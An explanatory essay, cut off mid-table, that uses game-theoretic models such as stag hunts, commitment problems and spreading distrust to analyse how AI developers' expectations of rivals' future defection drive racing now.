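# Arms races between AI developers: how the expectation of later defection drives competition now

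## What it means for an expected defection to drive a race now

In an AI arms race, companies or states build ever more capable AI models as fast as they can and accept some loss of safety to do so. The most advanced models come mainly from American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Chinese developers close behind. Several of the people who run these companies say that a slower pace would be better, but that they carry on because a rival would not stop, or would stop only for a while. If they are right, what developers expect rivals to do later affects how fast they build now.

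Two chief executives gave this explanation at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told a panel that a slightly slower pace might be good so that society could get the change right, "but that would require some coordination". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, thought AI might surpass humans at everything within one or two years. Hassabis's estimate was five to ten years, and Amodei said he preferred that timeline. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, told Amodei he could just slow down. He answered that geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" under which both sides slowed.

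In a separate Davos interview, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. He said "I think so," according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*, but added that a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees" on at least some minimum standards. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of the same month, that if every company in the democratic countries stopped, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", and that he did not see how anyone could convince them to stop.

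A developer shows *restraint* when it develops more slowly, or more safely, than it could. It *races* when it gives up some safety to develop as fast as it can, and it *defects* when it races even though others have shown restraint or agreed to it. Amodei's forecast about authoritarian countries is an example of *anticipated defection*, the belief that a rival will defect later.

### A belief held now

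An expected defection drives a race now through what developers currently believe, because a future event cannot cause a present one. If an American company trains a larger model now because it expects a Chinese laboratory to carry on through any pause, the cause is the company leaders' belief about that laboratory, which need not be true. Even if the laboratory's directors have privately resolved to stop on the day the Americans stop, the company does not know this and trains the model anyway. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows in a theoretical model that two firms that would both rather stop together will race until disaster strikes if each thinks it too unlikely that the other is the sort of firm that would stop.

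The expectation of defection was a cause of the racing if the developer would have acted differently had it believed something else about its rival, with the rival's actual plans unchanged. If the developer would have raced whatever it believed, the expectation was at most a reason it gave for racing.

The rival's plans have to be held fixed because a developer's beliefs about the rival usually change when those plans do. If a rival cancels a training run and a developer then slows down, the developer may now expect the rival to behave better in the future, or it may just face less competition this year. Seeing one event follow the other doesn't show which explanation is correct.

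A false belief about a rival can also become true because a developer acts on it. Suppose the American company races because of its mistaken view of the laboratory. The laboratory's directors had privately resolved to stop only if the Americans did, so they drop that plan when they see the company racing. A year later both are racing, and the company's fear seems to have been correct all along. A rival's racing now is therefore weak evidence that the fear was correct at the start.

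### How strong the belief has to be

Suppose two developers each choose once between restraint and racing, without seeing the other's choice. The entries below show how much each outcome is worth to one developer, counting money, safety and influence together. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| | Rival shows restraint | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Developer shows restraint | 4 | 0 |
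| Developer races | 3 | 2 |

The 0 represents the outcome Amodei feared in a 2025 talk in Paris: "If we don't build fast enough, then authoritarian countries could win" (transcribed in Gee, 2026, *Letters #314/315*). He weighed this against the risks of building too fast. Those risks are why joint racing scores only 2 here, while joint restraint scores 4.

If the developer thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, because it earns 4 if the rival also shows restraint and nothing otherwise. Racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. Racing is therefore better when 3 − *p* exceeds 4 − 4*p*, which happens when *p* exceeds one third. Against the same rival, a developer would show restraint if it estimated *p* at 30% but race if it estimated *p* at 40%.

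The threshold is below one half because racing against a rival that shows restraint loses only 1, the difference between 4 and 3, while showing restraint against a rival that races loses 2. So a developer will show restraint only if it thinks the odds are better than two to one that its rival will too. The threshold also complicates the causal test a little. Persuading a developer that its rival is 50% likely to race, rather than 90%, would not change what it does, even though its belief is still what keeps it racing.

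More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose that a single racer is enough to spoil everyone else's restraint, and that a developer gives each of its rivals an independent 10% chance of racing. With three rivals, the chance that at least one races is 27%, and the developer shows restraint. With four it is 34%, and the developer races, even though it still thinks each rival is 90% likely to show restraint. Hassabis's insistence on the whole world fits this arithmetic. So does Amodei's remark on the panel that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident they could work it out. He trusts Hassabis, but his distrust of China is enough to keep him racing.

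If the payoff of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a developer whose rival shows restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by showing restraint. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing too and nothing by holding back. It therefore races whatever it expects the rival to do, and no assurance about the rival would change its choice.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

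Game theorists call the version with 5 a *prisoner's dilemma* because racing is best for each player whatever the other does, though both prefer joint restraint to joint racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* traces the game to the researchers Flood and Dresher, who persuaded a couple of colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in early 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists.

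The version with 3 is a *stag hunt*, in which restraint is best if the other player shows restraint and racing is best if the other races. Two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a hare alone. In the simplest form of the story, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does. In the example above, a player who races does slightly better if the other shows restraint than if both race, just as a hunter who goes after hare does a little better when nobody else is chasing it. Skyrms still counts such cases as stag hunts in *The Stag Hunt*, provided the effect is small.

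The two games differ in their *equilibria*, the combinations of strategies in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for all players to race. The stag hunt has two stable equilibria, one in which all players hold back and one in which they all race, and which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other.

A developer that says "we race because they will" implies that its own payoffs would favor holding back if its rival did. In a prisoner's dilemma played once, the claim is false even if the rival is certain to race, because the developer would have raced anyway. If it can also choose how fast to race, its expectations might still determine its speed. The two developers need not have the same payoffs. If one gets 3 for racing alone and the other gets 5, the second races regardless, and the first races because it knows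 the second will. Both may say they are racing because the other will, but this is true only of the first.

Commentators nevertheless describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. After Davos, Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* described the executives as trapped in one, since each would prefer to slow down but none would do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the label on the ground that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, while a company or country that slows alone risks defeat. But both descriptions fit either game, because in each one joint restraint scores higher than joint racing (4 to 2) and lone restraint scores lower (0 to 2). The games differ in whether a developer whose rival has really stopped would do better to stop as well or to race on alone, which neither description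 covers.

The Davos remarks are relevant here, but not decisive. Fudenberg and Koh take them to suggest that each firm would prefer to slow down, but only if its rivals did too, as in a stag hunt. In their model, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does while the risk of disaster is small, and comes to prefer slowing down together once that risk is large relative to the profit from going further. The same two companies could therefore start in something like a prisoner's dilemma and later move into a stag hunt.

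Still, Chang asked Hassabis whether he would *advocate* a pause that everyone was willing to join, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma would also say yes to that, because it prefers 4 to 2. Nonzero also pointed out that the answer was easy to give, since nobody expected the other companies to agree. Even in the stag hunt, a developer that means to race earns 3 instead of 2 if its rival shows restraint, so it has a motive to profess restraint whatever it intends. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but their public statements should be discounted for the same reasons.

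Even when a single round is a prisoner's dilemma, the expectation of later defection can drive racing now if the game repeats. Suppose the developers face the payoffs with 5 and choose again every year. Racing this year against a rival that shows restraint gains a developer an extra 1. If the rival responds by racing from then on, the developer's payoff falls from 4 to 2 in every later year. A developer that cares enough about those years will show restraint, as long as it expects the rival to keep doing so in return. If it expects the rival to race next year no matter what, it has no future cooperation to protect and may as well take the extra 1 now.

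### Other reasons to race

A developer may race without any view about what its rival will do later. The most obvious other motive is profit. At Davos, Amodei said that Anthropic's revenue had gone from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025, and in his essay he put the money to be made from AI at "literally trillions of dollars per year". If profit raises the payoff of racing alone above that of joint restraint, the developer's belief about its rival makes no difference, as in the version with 5. Some developers may even do better when everyone races than when everyone shows restraint, and they would reject even a perfectly enforced pause.

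Below that point, the more a developer would gain by racing alone, the less it has to suspect its rival before it races. Raising the payoff of racing alone from 3 to 3.8 leaves the game a stag hunt but lowers the threshold from one third to one eleventh, so a slight suspicion is enough. The developer could then truthfully say that the suspicion made the difference, though a critic would also be right that the money did.

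It is harder to tell whether a developer is reacting to a defection that has already happened or anticipating one, because developers tend to mention both together. Amodei was describing the present when he said that adversaries were building the technology "at a similar pace", but his doubt about an enforceable agreement was a forecast. If a rival stopped, a developer that was only reacting would stop too, whereas one that anticipated defection would keep going because it expected the pause to end.

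A developer may also race because it is behind. Minton Beddoes recalled on the panel that a year earlier people had still thought of Google DeepMind as lagging OpenAI, and Hassabis said that returning to the top of the leaderboards had taken intensity, focus and something of a startup mentality. A developer in that position has a reason to speed up even if it is certain that the leader will never break an agreement, because it wants to close an existing gap. A promise of restraint from the leader could give it more reason to speed up, since a leader that slows down is easier to catch.

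## Three arguments from a rival's later defection to action today

Theorists have found three reasons why a developer that expects its rival to defect in a few years might race now rather than continue joint restraint until then. If both developers know when the competition will end, the expectation of defection in the last round can undermine cooperation in every earlier round. If the rival is growing stronger, the developer may do better to use its own strength while it still has it. And if a few developers would race purely for gain, fear of them can lead the others to race too, even when nearly all developers would prefer joint restraint.

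### Unraveling from a known end

Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma described above once a year for five years, and both know that the fifth year is the last. Each gets 4 a year if both show restraint and 2 a year if both race. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the fifth year, restraint can't bring any later restraint in return, so both race. In the fourth year, each knows that the other will race in the fifth whatever happens now, so both race then too. The same reasoning applies to the third year, the second and the first. Each developer gets 10 over the five years, although joint restraint throughout would have given each 20.

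Game theorists call this *backward induction* because a player works out what will happen in the last round and reasons back to the present. Cooperation would break down whether the game had five rounds or fifty.

In AI, the last round would most naturally be the moment when someone gains a decisive lead. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, use the term *decisive strategic advantage* for the ability to get one's way across all levers of power and to keep that position indefinitely. They doubt that AI will make this possible, because the leader would also have to make retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, bearable. But they point out that states usually hold one another to account through repeated dealings, and that a state with such an advantage might no longer care how others dealt with it. By backward induction, a developer that expects the contest to end this way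 in five years has no reason to hold back this year.

The argument holds only if the last round is a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the payoffs come to resemble a stag hunt as the danger of disaster grows. In a stag hunt, two developers can both hold back even in the final round, so cooperation in earlier rounds need not unravel. A decisive lead would have the opposite effect by making it extremely profitable to race alone at the end.

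The argument also depends on a known end date, and Amodei and Hassabis differ by years on when AI might surpass humans. If there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round, the 2 a year that a developer can expect to lose once its rival retaliates at least offsets the 1 it gains by racing first. This holds only if there is no known latest end date. If both developers know that the contest will be over by 2036 at the latest, they will race in 2036 if they get that far, and the same reasoning then leads them to race in each earlier year.

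Even so, the doubt about the number of rounds can be slight. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible after a very small departure from common knowledge of that number. A fact is common knowledge when each player knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Doubt about the rival's character can also make restraint worthwhile. Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, assumed that one player sees a small chance that the other is committed to tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the opponent's previous move. Suppose that 50 rounds remain and the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival plays tit-for-tat. The developer can show restraint until the rival races, then race in every later round. Compared with joint racing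 throughout, it loses at most 2, once, if the rival is an ordinary opportunist. If the rival does play tit-for-tat, the developer gains 2 in each of 50 rounds, or 100 in all. A 10% chance of gaining 100 is worth 10, well above the possible loss of 2.

The opportunist then has a reason to show restraint. If it races while the other developer is holding back, it reveals itself as an opportunist, and both race from then on. By imitating tit-for-tat, it can keep collecting 4 a round until the end is near. Kreps and colleagues prove that there is an upper limit on the number of rounds in which anyone races. The limit depends on the payoffs and on the 10%, but not on the length of the game. With the payoffs used here, and leaving aside equilibria that are worse for both players than another equilibrium, nobody races while more than 73 rounds remain. In a game of a thousand rounds, both developers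 therefore show restraint for at least 927. Kreps and colleagues add that their limit is loose, so the period of racing may be much shorter. Andreoni and Miller later tested the model in the laboratory in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*.

The opportunist may not have to fool anyone. Kreps and colleagues consider a developer that knows its rival is an opportunist, while the rival is unsure whether the developer knows. The rival keeps pretending otherwise in the hope of deceiving the developer, and the developer pretends to believe it, because both do better that way.

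This is less reassuring for AI developers if they expect few rounds to remain, because restraint then requires more trust in the rival. If each round is a new generation of models and a decisive lead is two generations away, a 10% chance that the rival plays tit-for-tat is far too low to justify restraint. Against tit-for-tat, a developer that shows restraint now and races in the last round gets 4 and then 5, or 9 in all. Against an opportunist, it gets 0 and then 2. If it races in both rounds, it gets a total of 7 against tit-for-tat and 4 against the opportunist. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the developer thinks its rival is more likely than not to play tit-for-tat.

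A developer may have no reason to think its rival follows a fixed rule like tit-for-tat, but may suspect that the rival would rather not race alone, as in a stag hunt. Kreps and colleagues found that this kind of doubt about payoffs does less to sustain cooperation. If only one side is unsure of the other's payoffs, both race in every round. If both are unsure, long cooperation becomes possible, but racing from the start is still an equilibrium, because each side will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

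### A promise the stronger side would not keep

Backward induction treats the two developers as equally strong throughout. Political scientists who study war have looked more closely at shifts in strength from one side to the other. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) asked why wars happen even though they are costly. Since fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, some division would always leave both better off than a war would. One reason they may fail to agree to it is a *commitment problem*, in which one side can't make a promise now that it will still be in its interest to keep later.

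*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) gives a general condition for this to lead to fighting, which the following example uses. Two states dispute a territory that yields 1 a year. A yield next year is worth 0.9 of the same yield today, so the whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One of the states is declining, and it would win a war today with probability 0.6. War would reduce each side's payoff by 1. Fighting today is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state.

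Next year the declining state's chance of winning a war will drop to 0.2 and stay there. A war will then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it. If the rising state dictates terms from next year on, it needs to offer no more than 1. Even if the rising state hands over all of this year's yield to keep the peace, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 to the declining state, so the declining state attacks now.

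The result would be the same if the rising state promised more. Next year it could get 0.8 × 10 − 1, or 7, by fighting. It will not keep any promise that leaves it with less than 7, so the most it can credibly promise is the remaining 3. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3, or 3.7, which is still less than 5.

Both states would gain if the rising one could bind itself to an agreement. Suppose it gave up this year's yield and promised to share the territory equally from next year on. The declining state would get 1 + 0.9 × 5, or 5.5, instead of the 5 it expects from war, and the rising state would get 4.5 instead of the 3 it expects from a war today. But next year the rising state would get 5 by keeping the agreement and could get 7 by breaking it, and the declining state knows this. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* makes the general point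 that both sides would like a guarantee but know it would be worthless once the rising state is stronger.

In this argument, neither side has misjudged the other. The rising state really would defect later, though it may regret that it can't be trusted, so learning more about it doesn't help. Powell's example is Britain in 1939, which moved toward war as it became more certain about what Hitler wanted. Similarly, if inspectors found that a Chinese laboratory was honoring a pause, an American company would learn little about what the laboratory would do once it had caught up.

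Powell's condition applies beyond war, wherever two sides divide a stream of benefits, can't bind themselves to future divisions, and can each use their present strength to lock in a share at some cost. An AI developer with a lead can lock in a share by continuing to race while it is ahead. If it pauses and its rival catches up, it will have less bargaining power when the rival makes its next decision. In the numerical example, 0.6 then becomes the leader's chance of winning an all-out race today, the cost of 1 is the safety it gives up by racing, and 0.2 is its chance of winning if it pauses and the rival uses the pause to overtake it.

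The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the declining side's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, the rising side could credibly promise it as much as 5 next year, waiting would be worth up to 5.5, and the two could agree. They could also agree with the fall to 0.2 if a fight cost each side more than about 1.7 instead of 1. Powell's condition compares the size of the shift with the amount peace would save, so the two sides may be able to agree if the shift is slow or if both would find a fight ruinous.

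Suppose the declining side is unsure whether its strength will fall to 0.2 or stay at 0.6. If it expects the most generous terms the rival could credibly offer, it will wait as long as it puts the chance of the fall below about 64%. That threshold drops to about 14% if it expects the rival to drive the hardest possible bargain.

A pause may itself cause the shift in power. Powell discusses states that bargain over things that confer power, such as the Golan Heights, where each concession makes the next demand harder to resist. Fearon showed that states can still make the first concession if power changes smoothly with each small one, because the two sides can keep adjusting the terms. A small concession that produces a sudden jump in power can lead to war. In Powell's version, if war destroys a tenth of the territory's value, fighting is certain only if the jump changes the chance of winning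 by at least 11 percentage points. A pause that narrows a lead month by month is therefore less dangerous than one that lets the rival cross some threshold all at once, such as building AI that can improve itself without human researchers.

Powell also describes a motive that doesn't depend on a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival forever but find the expense unbearable. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might force the United States to consider starting a war at the best possible moment. The United States never started that war, but a developer that spends more every year just to keep up with its rivals is similarly tempted to try to end the race.

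The obvious solution to a commitment problem is to have someone enforce the promise. Two companies in the same country can sign a contract that a court can make them honor. Powell notes that people in a contract dispute accept binding arbitration because the loser can't walk away from the ruling. States have no such court. This fits Amodei's remark that he and Hassabis could work things out if China were not in the running, since any agreement between them would at least fall under laws that both have to obey.

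### How a leader might make its promise credible

When no court can enforce a state's promises, the state can try to show through its actions that it will keep them. Patell and Guest examine how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not use a decisive AI lead to destroy them as independent states. Without that assurance, an adversary might attack before the United States gained that lead. Patell and Guest call such a policy "restraint", but it limits how a state uses a lead, not how fast it develops AI, so a state could follow it while racing as fast as it can.

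They sort *costly signals*, actions whose expense is supposed to make a promise believable, by when the state pays:

- With *tied hands*, it pays only if it breaks its promise. A president who vows in public to respect other countries' sovereignty risks a loss of reputation by going back on it.
- *Sunk costs* fall due at once, whatever the state does later. Part of the cost of mobilizing troops is of this kind.
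- *Installment costs* fall due later, again whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a base abroad.
- *Reducible costs* fall due at once, but the state can recover them by keeping its promise. It might, for instance, place assets with a third party that would return them only if it behaved.

Sunk and installment costs fail as signals here. Suppose that abusing a decisive lead is worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a benign one, and that either state would lose 5 if the adversary launched a preventive attack. A benign state will give up as much as 5 to send a signal that averts the attack. An aggressive state will give up as much as 55, because the signal also preserves its chance to win 50. The aggressive state will therefore send any such signal that a benign state would send, and then abuse its lead anyway, so the adversary learns nothing from the signal.

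Tied hands can work if the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 50. The adversary still can't tell which kind of state it is facing, but it no longer needs to, because even an aggressive state would keep its promise. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, particularly if the deception paid off, and foreign governments might no longer be able to punish anyone. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift problem*, in which penalties that look heavy today may seem trivial to a state that AI has made enormously rich and strong. They also describe a *type shift problem*, which is that governments change, and leaders with modest aims may become more ambitious when dominance comes within reach.

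Reducible costs seem more promising to them because these costs don't depend on anyone's outrage. The United States might house many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. But a state with a decisive lead might be able to take the chips back by force, and to be safe it would have to strike the host and its adversary at the same time. No one knows how many chips would be enough, either.

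A state might also give up the option of abusing its lead altogether, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. It could build AI models that lack the relevant abilities or refuse to use them. They identify several obstacles. Developers can't yet make models refuse reliably, an otherwise harmless model may produce inventions with military uses, and each model would have to pass the guarantee on to the models it helps to build. An adversary would also want proof that no other powerful model was running in a secret data center.

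Patell and Guest conclude that an adversary who is certain of both a decisive American lead and American ill will is very hard to reassure. Real adversaries are likely to be unsure whether such a lead is possible, whether the United States will get it and whether it would abuse it. They might also expect the lead to be temporary. Several weak signals together might then reduce their fear enough to keep them from acting. As the 64% and 14% in the example above show, there is a wide range in which such reassurance could succeed or fail, depending on what the declining side expects from later bargaining. The proposals remain theoretical, and Patell and Guest place the stronger ones far outside normal national security policy.

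### Distrust that spreads

Fear of what a rival will do can cause conflict even when both sides want peace and neither is growing stronger. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling described a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Neither wants to shoot, but each may think that the other is about to, or that the other thinks that *he* is about to, and so on. Schelling asked whether small initial probabilities of attack could multiply in this way even between two rational players.

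Schelling's first answer was that the two sides' fears of attack don't build on one another. In his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, he gives each player 1 if both hold fire, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for being the victim of one, and 0 if both attack. Each player also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or out of madness. If that chance is 20% for each, holding fire is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so both choose to hold fire. If it is 80% for each, both attack. The fears don't compound because this chance either justifies an attack by itself or gives neither side a reason to worry about the other's worrying. They did compound when Schelling assumed instead that the players shoot out of nervousness, and that each one's twitching makes the other twitch more.

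Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, note that Schelling also built a model in which the fears spread because of false alarms. Each side knows that the other may attack by mistake because its warning system is imperfect, and this makes both readier to attack. Baliga and Sjöström's own model relies on differences in leaders' motives rather than on nervousness or false alarms. Two countries each decide whether to arm without knowing how reluctant the other is to do so. A leader may be reluctant because of the expense, conscience or other plans. Some leaders would arm even if they were sure that the other side would not. Most would arm only out of fear, but they differ in how much fear it takes.

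Suppose the cost of arming is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. A country that arms alone gains 1, minus its cost. A country that is unarmed against an armed rival loses 10. If a country thinks its rival will arm with probability *p*, it does better by arming when its cost is below (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 10.

A country that expects no one to arm will arm only if its cost of arming is below 1, which is true of 10% of countries. Every country can work this out, so each knows that the chance of facing an armed rival is at least 10%. At that probability, arming is worthwhile for any country whose cost is below 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.9. That raises the chance of an armed rival to 19%, which makes arming worthwhile for costs up to 0.81 × 1 + 0.19 × 10, or 2.71. The cutoff rises to 3.44 in the next step and keeps climbing toward 10, at which point every country arms.

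Ninety percent of the countries in this example would have preferred mutual disarmament. Making the aggressive ones rarer doesn't help. If arming alone gained only 0.1, just 1% of countries would arm for gain, but the cutoff would still creep all the way to 10. The result depends instead on the size of the loss and on how costs are distributed:

| Loss from being unarmed against an armed rival | Cutoff at which the spread stops | Share of countries that arm |
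|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.67 | 17% |
| 8 | 3.33 | 33% |
| 9 | 5 | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 100% |

With a loss of 5, the 10% who arm for gain frighten another 7% into arming, and arming spreads no further. Between 8 and 10, a small increase in the loss greatly increases the share of countries that arm. Arming can also stop spreading because too few countries have costs just above those of the countries already arming. If most costs lie near the top of the range, so that only 1% of countries have a cost below 1 and only 4% a cost below 2, the cutoff stops at 1.11 even when the loss is 10, and just over 1% of countries arm. Baliga and Sjöström prove more generally that everyone arms if, at every cost level, the share of countries with a lower cost is at least that cost divided by the loss.

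For AI developers, arming corresponds to racing. The cost depends on how much safety and money a developer gives up by racing, and how much it minds. The loss is what it expects to suffer if a rival gets far ahead. Developers who are a little less worried about safety might start to race and push those who are slightly more worried to follow, and so on through the industry. It is reasonable to assume that motives are private, because outsiders can't readily observe how much a chief executive minds a risk.

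The arms race in this model requires mutual distrust. Baliga and Sjöström show that if everyone knew one country's true cost of arming, and it was not very low, peace would again be possible with a probability close to 1, as long as the gain from arming alone is small. A developer that could prove its own motives might therefore calm its rival without learning anything about the rival's. In this respect the problem is easier to solve than a commitment problem, in which both sides would still be tempted to defect even if they knew each other's motives perfectly.

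### Why talk can help

Motives are hard to prove. Like the chief executives, every country has a reason to sound peaceful whatever it intends, so others can't learn its intentions from what it says. The game theorist Robert Aumann raised this difficulty about stag hunts in general.

Baliga and Sjöström nevertheless found an equilibrium in which talk prevents most arms races. Before deciding whether to arm, each country calls itself a dove or a hawk. The countries they call normal, which have high arming costs, say "dove" and mean it. Countries with very low costs also say "dove", but arm anyway. Countries with fairly low costs say "hawk". If both say "hawk", neither arms. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both arm. If both say "dove", only those with very low costs arm.

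Surprisingly, two countries that both declare themselves hawks should leave each other alone. A country with a fairly low cost of arming wants above all to match what its rival does. It says "hawk" because it will accept a lower chance of peace in return for certainty about what comes next. If its rival also says "hawk", it learns that the rival is cautious in the same way and is not arming for gain. Truly aggressive countries say "dove" because that gives them the best chance of arming against an unarmed rival. Normal countries also say "dove", but they do so because saying "hawk" would draw them into arms races too often.

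Because the countries in between no longer say "dove", a normal country that hears "dove" is dealing either with a country like itself or with a rare impostor. The impostors can no longer frighten the countries in between, because those countries have identified themselves, so fear stops spreading from one group to the next.

Talk can prevent an arms race only if countries that would arm for gain are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race becomes very unlikely as their share approaches zero, but this result doesn't cover the 10% in the example above. With a loss of 12 and a gain of 0.1, 1% of countries would arm for gain, and solving the equations gives about 80% sincere doves, 15% insincere doves and 5% hawks. Every pair would arm without talk, but with it 63% of pairs remain at peace, and in another 24% an insincere dove arms against a sincere one.

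These figures suggest that the chief executives' professed wish at Davos to slow down may do some good, even though it doesn't reveal whether they are sincere. If most developers are sincere, an exchange of peaceful statements can make it reasonable for them to hold back, though some will lose out by trusting an insincere rival. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler as an example of the insincere dove. In 1935 he signed a naval agreement that limited the German fleet to 35% of the British, with no intention of respecting it.

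### Self-fulfilling prophecy and the language of a race

Talk can spread fear as well as contain it. In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term *self-fulfilling prophecy* for a false belief that comes true because people act on it. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers hear a rumor that it is failing and all withdraw their money. Baliga and Sjöström note that bank runs have the same structure as the arms races they model.

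In the arms race with a loss of 10, each country correctly predicts that its rival will arm. If it concludes from this that the rival is aggressive, it is usually wrong, because nine times out of ten the rival armed out of fear and would have preferred not to. A developer that misreads a racing rival in this way will probably find it harder to trust the next agreement.

Several writers have worried that talk of an AI arms race could have this effect. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguishes the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative, and the harms it mentions include corner-cutting on safety and a greater danger of conflict. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) cites Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whoever leads in AI will "become the ruler of the world", and argues that the arms-race narrative rests on a mistaken view of the dangers and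 creates significant new ones.

In the example of the spreading fear, such language could matter in two ways. Saying that the loser will lose everything raises the loss that developers expect from falling behind. If that loss rises from 5 to 10, the share of developers that race rises from 17% to 100%, even though none of them has become more eager for gain. Saying that the Chinese, or the Americans, will never stop makes developers think they are more likely to face a racing rival, which raises the cutoff directly. The same language would change little where the loss is small and costs are high.

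It is harder to say how much of the present race comes from language, since people may be describing a race that already exists. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe that the rhetoric also reflects real changes, such as companies' competition for a limited number of researchers and China's announced goal of global leadership. They ask whether a different framing could encourage collaboration, but a new framing can't help much if developers have good grounds for their fears.

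An aggressive move doesn't always provoke aggression in return, either. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) analyzes a bargaining game in which an aggressive move by one side makes the other more aggressive only if conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, it makes the other side more inclined to back down. A developer that believes a race could end in disaster for everyone might therefore slow down in response to a rival that is racing.

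## Whether racing pays if the rival will race anyway

When a rival is certain to race, a developer that races too improves its chance of coming first. But it may also make a disaster more likely, and a disaster would hurt the developer whoever caused it. Racing is therefore worthwhile only if the better chance of winning outweighs the added danger. Theorists have modeled this choice since 2013 and reached opposite answers, mostly because they disagree about how much danger a second racer adds.

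### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents an early model in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a known maximum, and each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works, and if the AI fails, disaster strikes everyone. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works and 0 in a disaster. Its payoff from a rival's success depends on the "enmity" between them. At full enmity, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

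Suppose there are two teams with full enmity and a maximum capability of 1, and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by one percentage point. That gain is worth more the safer the team is, because a win has value only if it doesn't end in disaster. The cut also adds a percentage point of risk in the half of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at a safety level of 50%, which makes the chance of disaster 50%. With five teams, each would win only a fifth of the time without the cut, so the added risk matters less. Safety falls to 20% and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. With two teams and half the enmity, neither team cuts safety.

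More information can also raise the danger. If the maximum capability is 2 instead of 1, capability matters more than cutting safety, and two teams that know nothing about either team's capability take no risks. If each team knows its own capability, the chance of disaster is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate. If both capabilities are public, the chance rises to 42%, because a leader with a close rival has to cut safety to stay ahead.

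In this model, some team always builds the AI, and a disaster is never worse for a team than the success of a rival it hates completely. Armstrong and colleagues explain how competition erodes safety, but they therefore can't determine whether some disasters are so bad that a developer should prefer to lose.

### When the danger is the same with one racer or two

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, measures the possible disaster in the same units as the prize. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the paper's model, two countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated one, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The winner receives *A* and the other country receives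 *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to *x*. If either or both accelerate, each country bears an expected loss *c* from the risk of catastrophe.

Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%. One country's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Danger costs 1 | Danger costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
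| It races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| It holds back alone | 3 | 1 |

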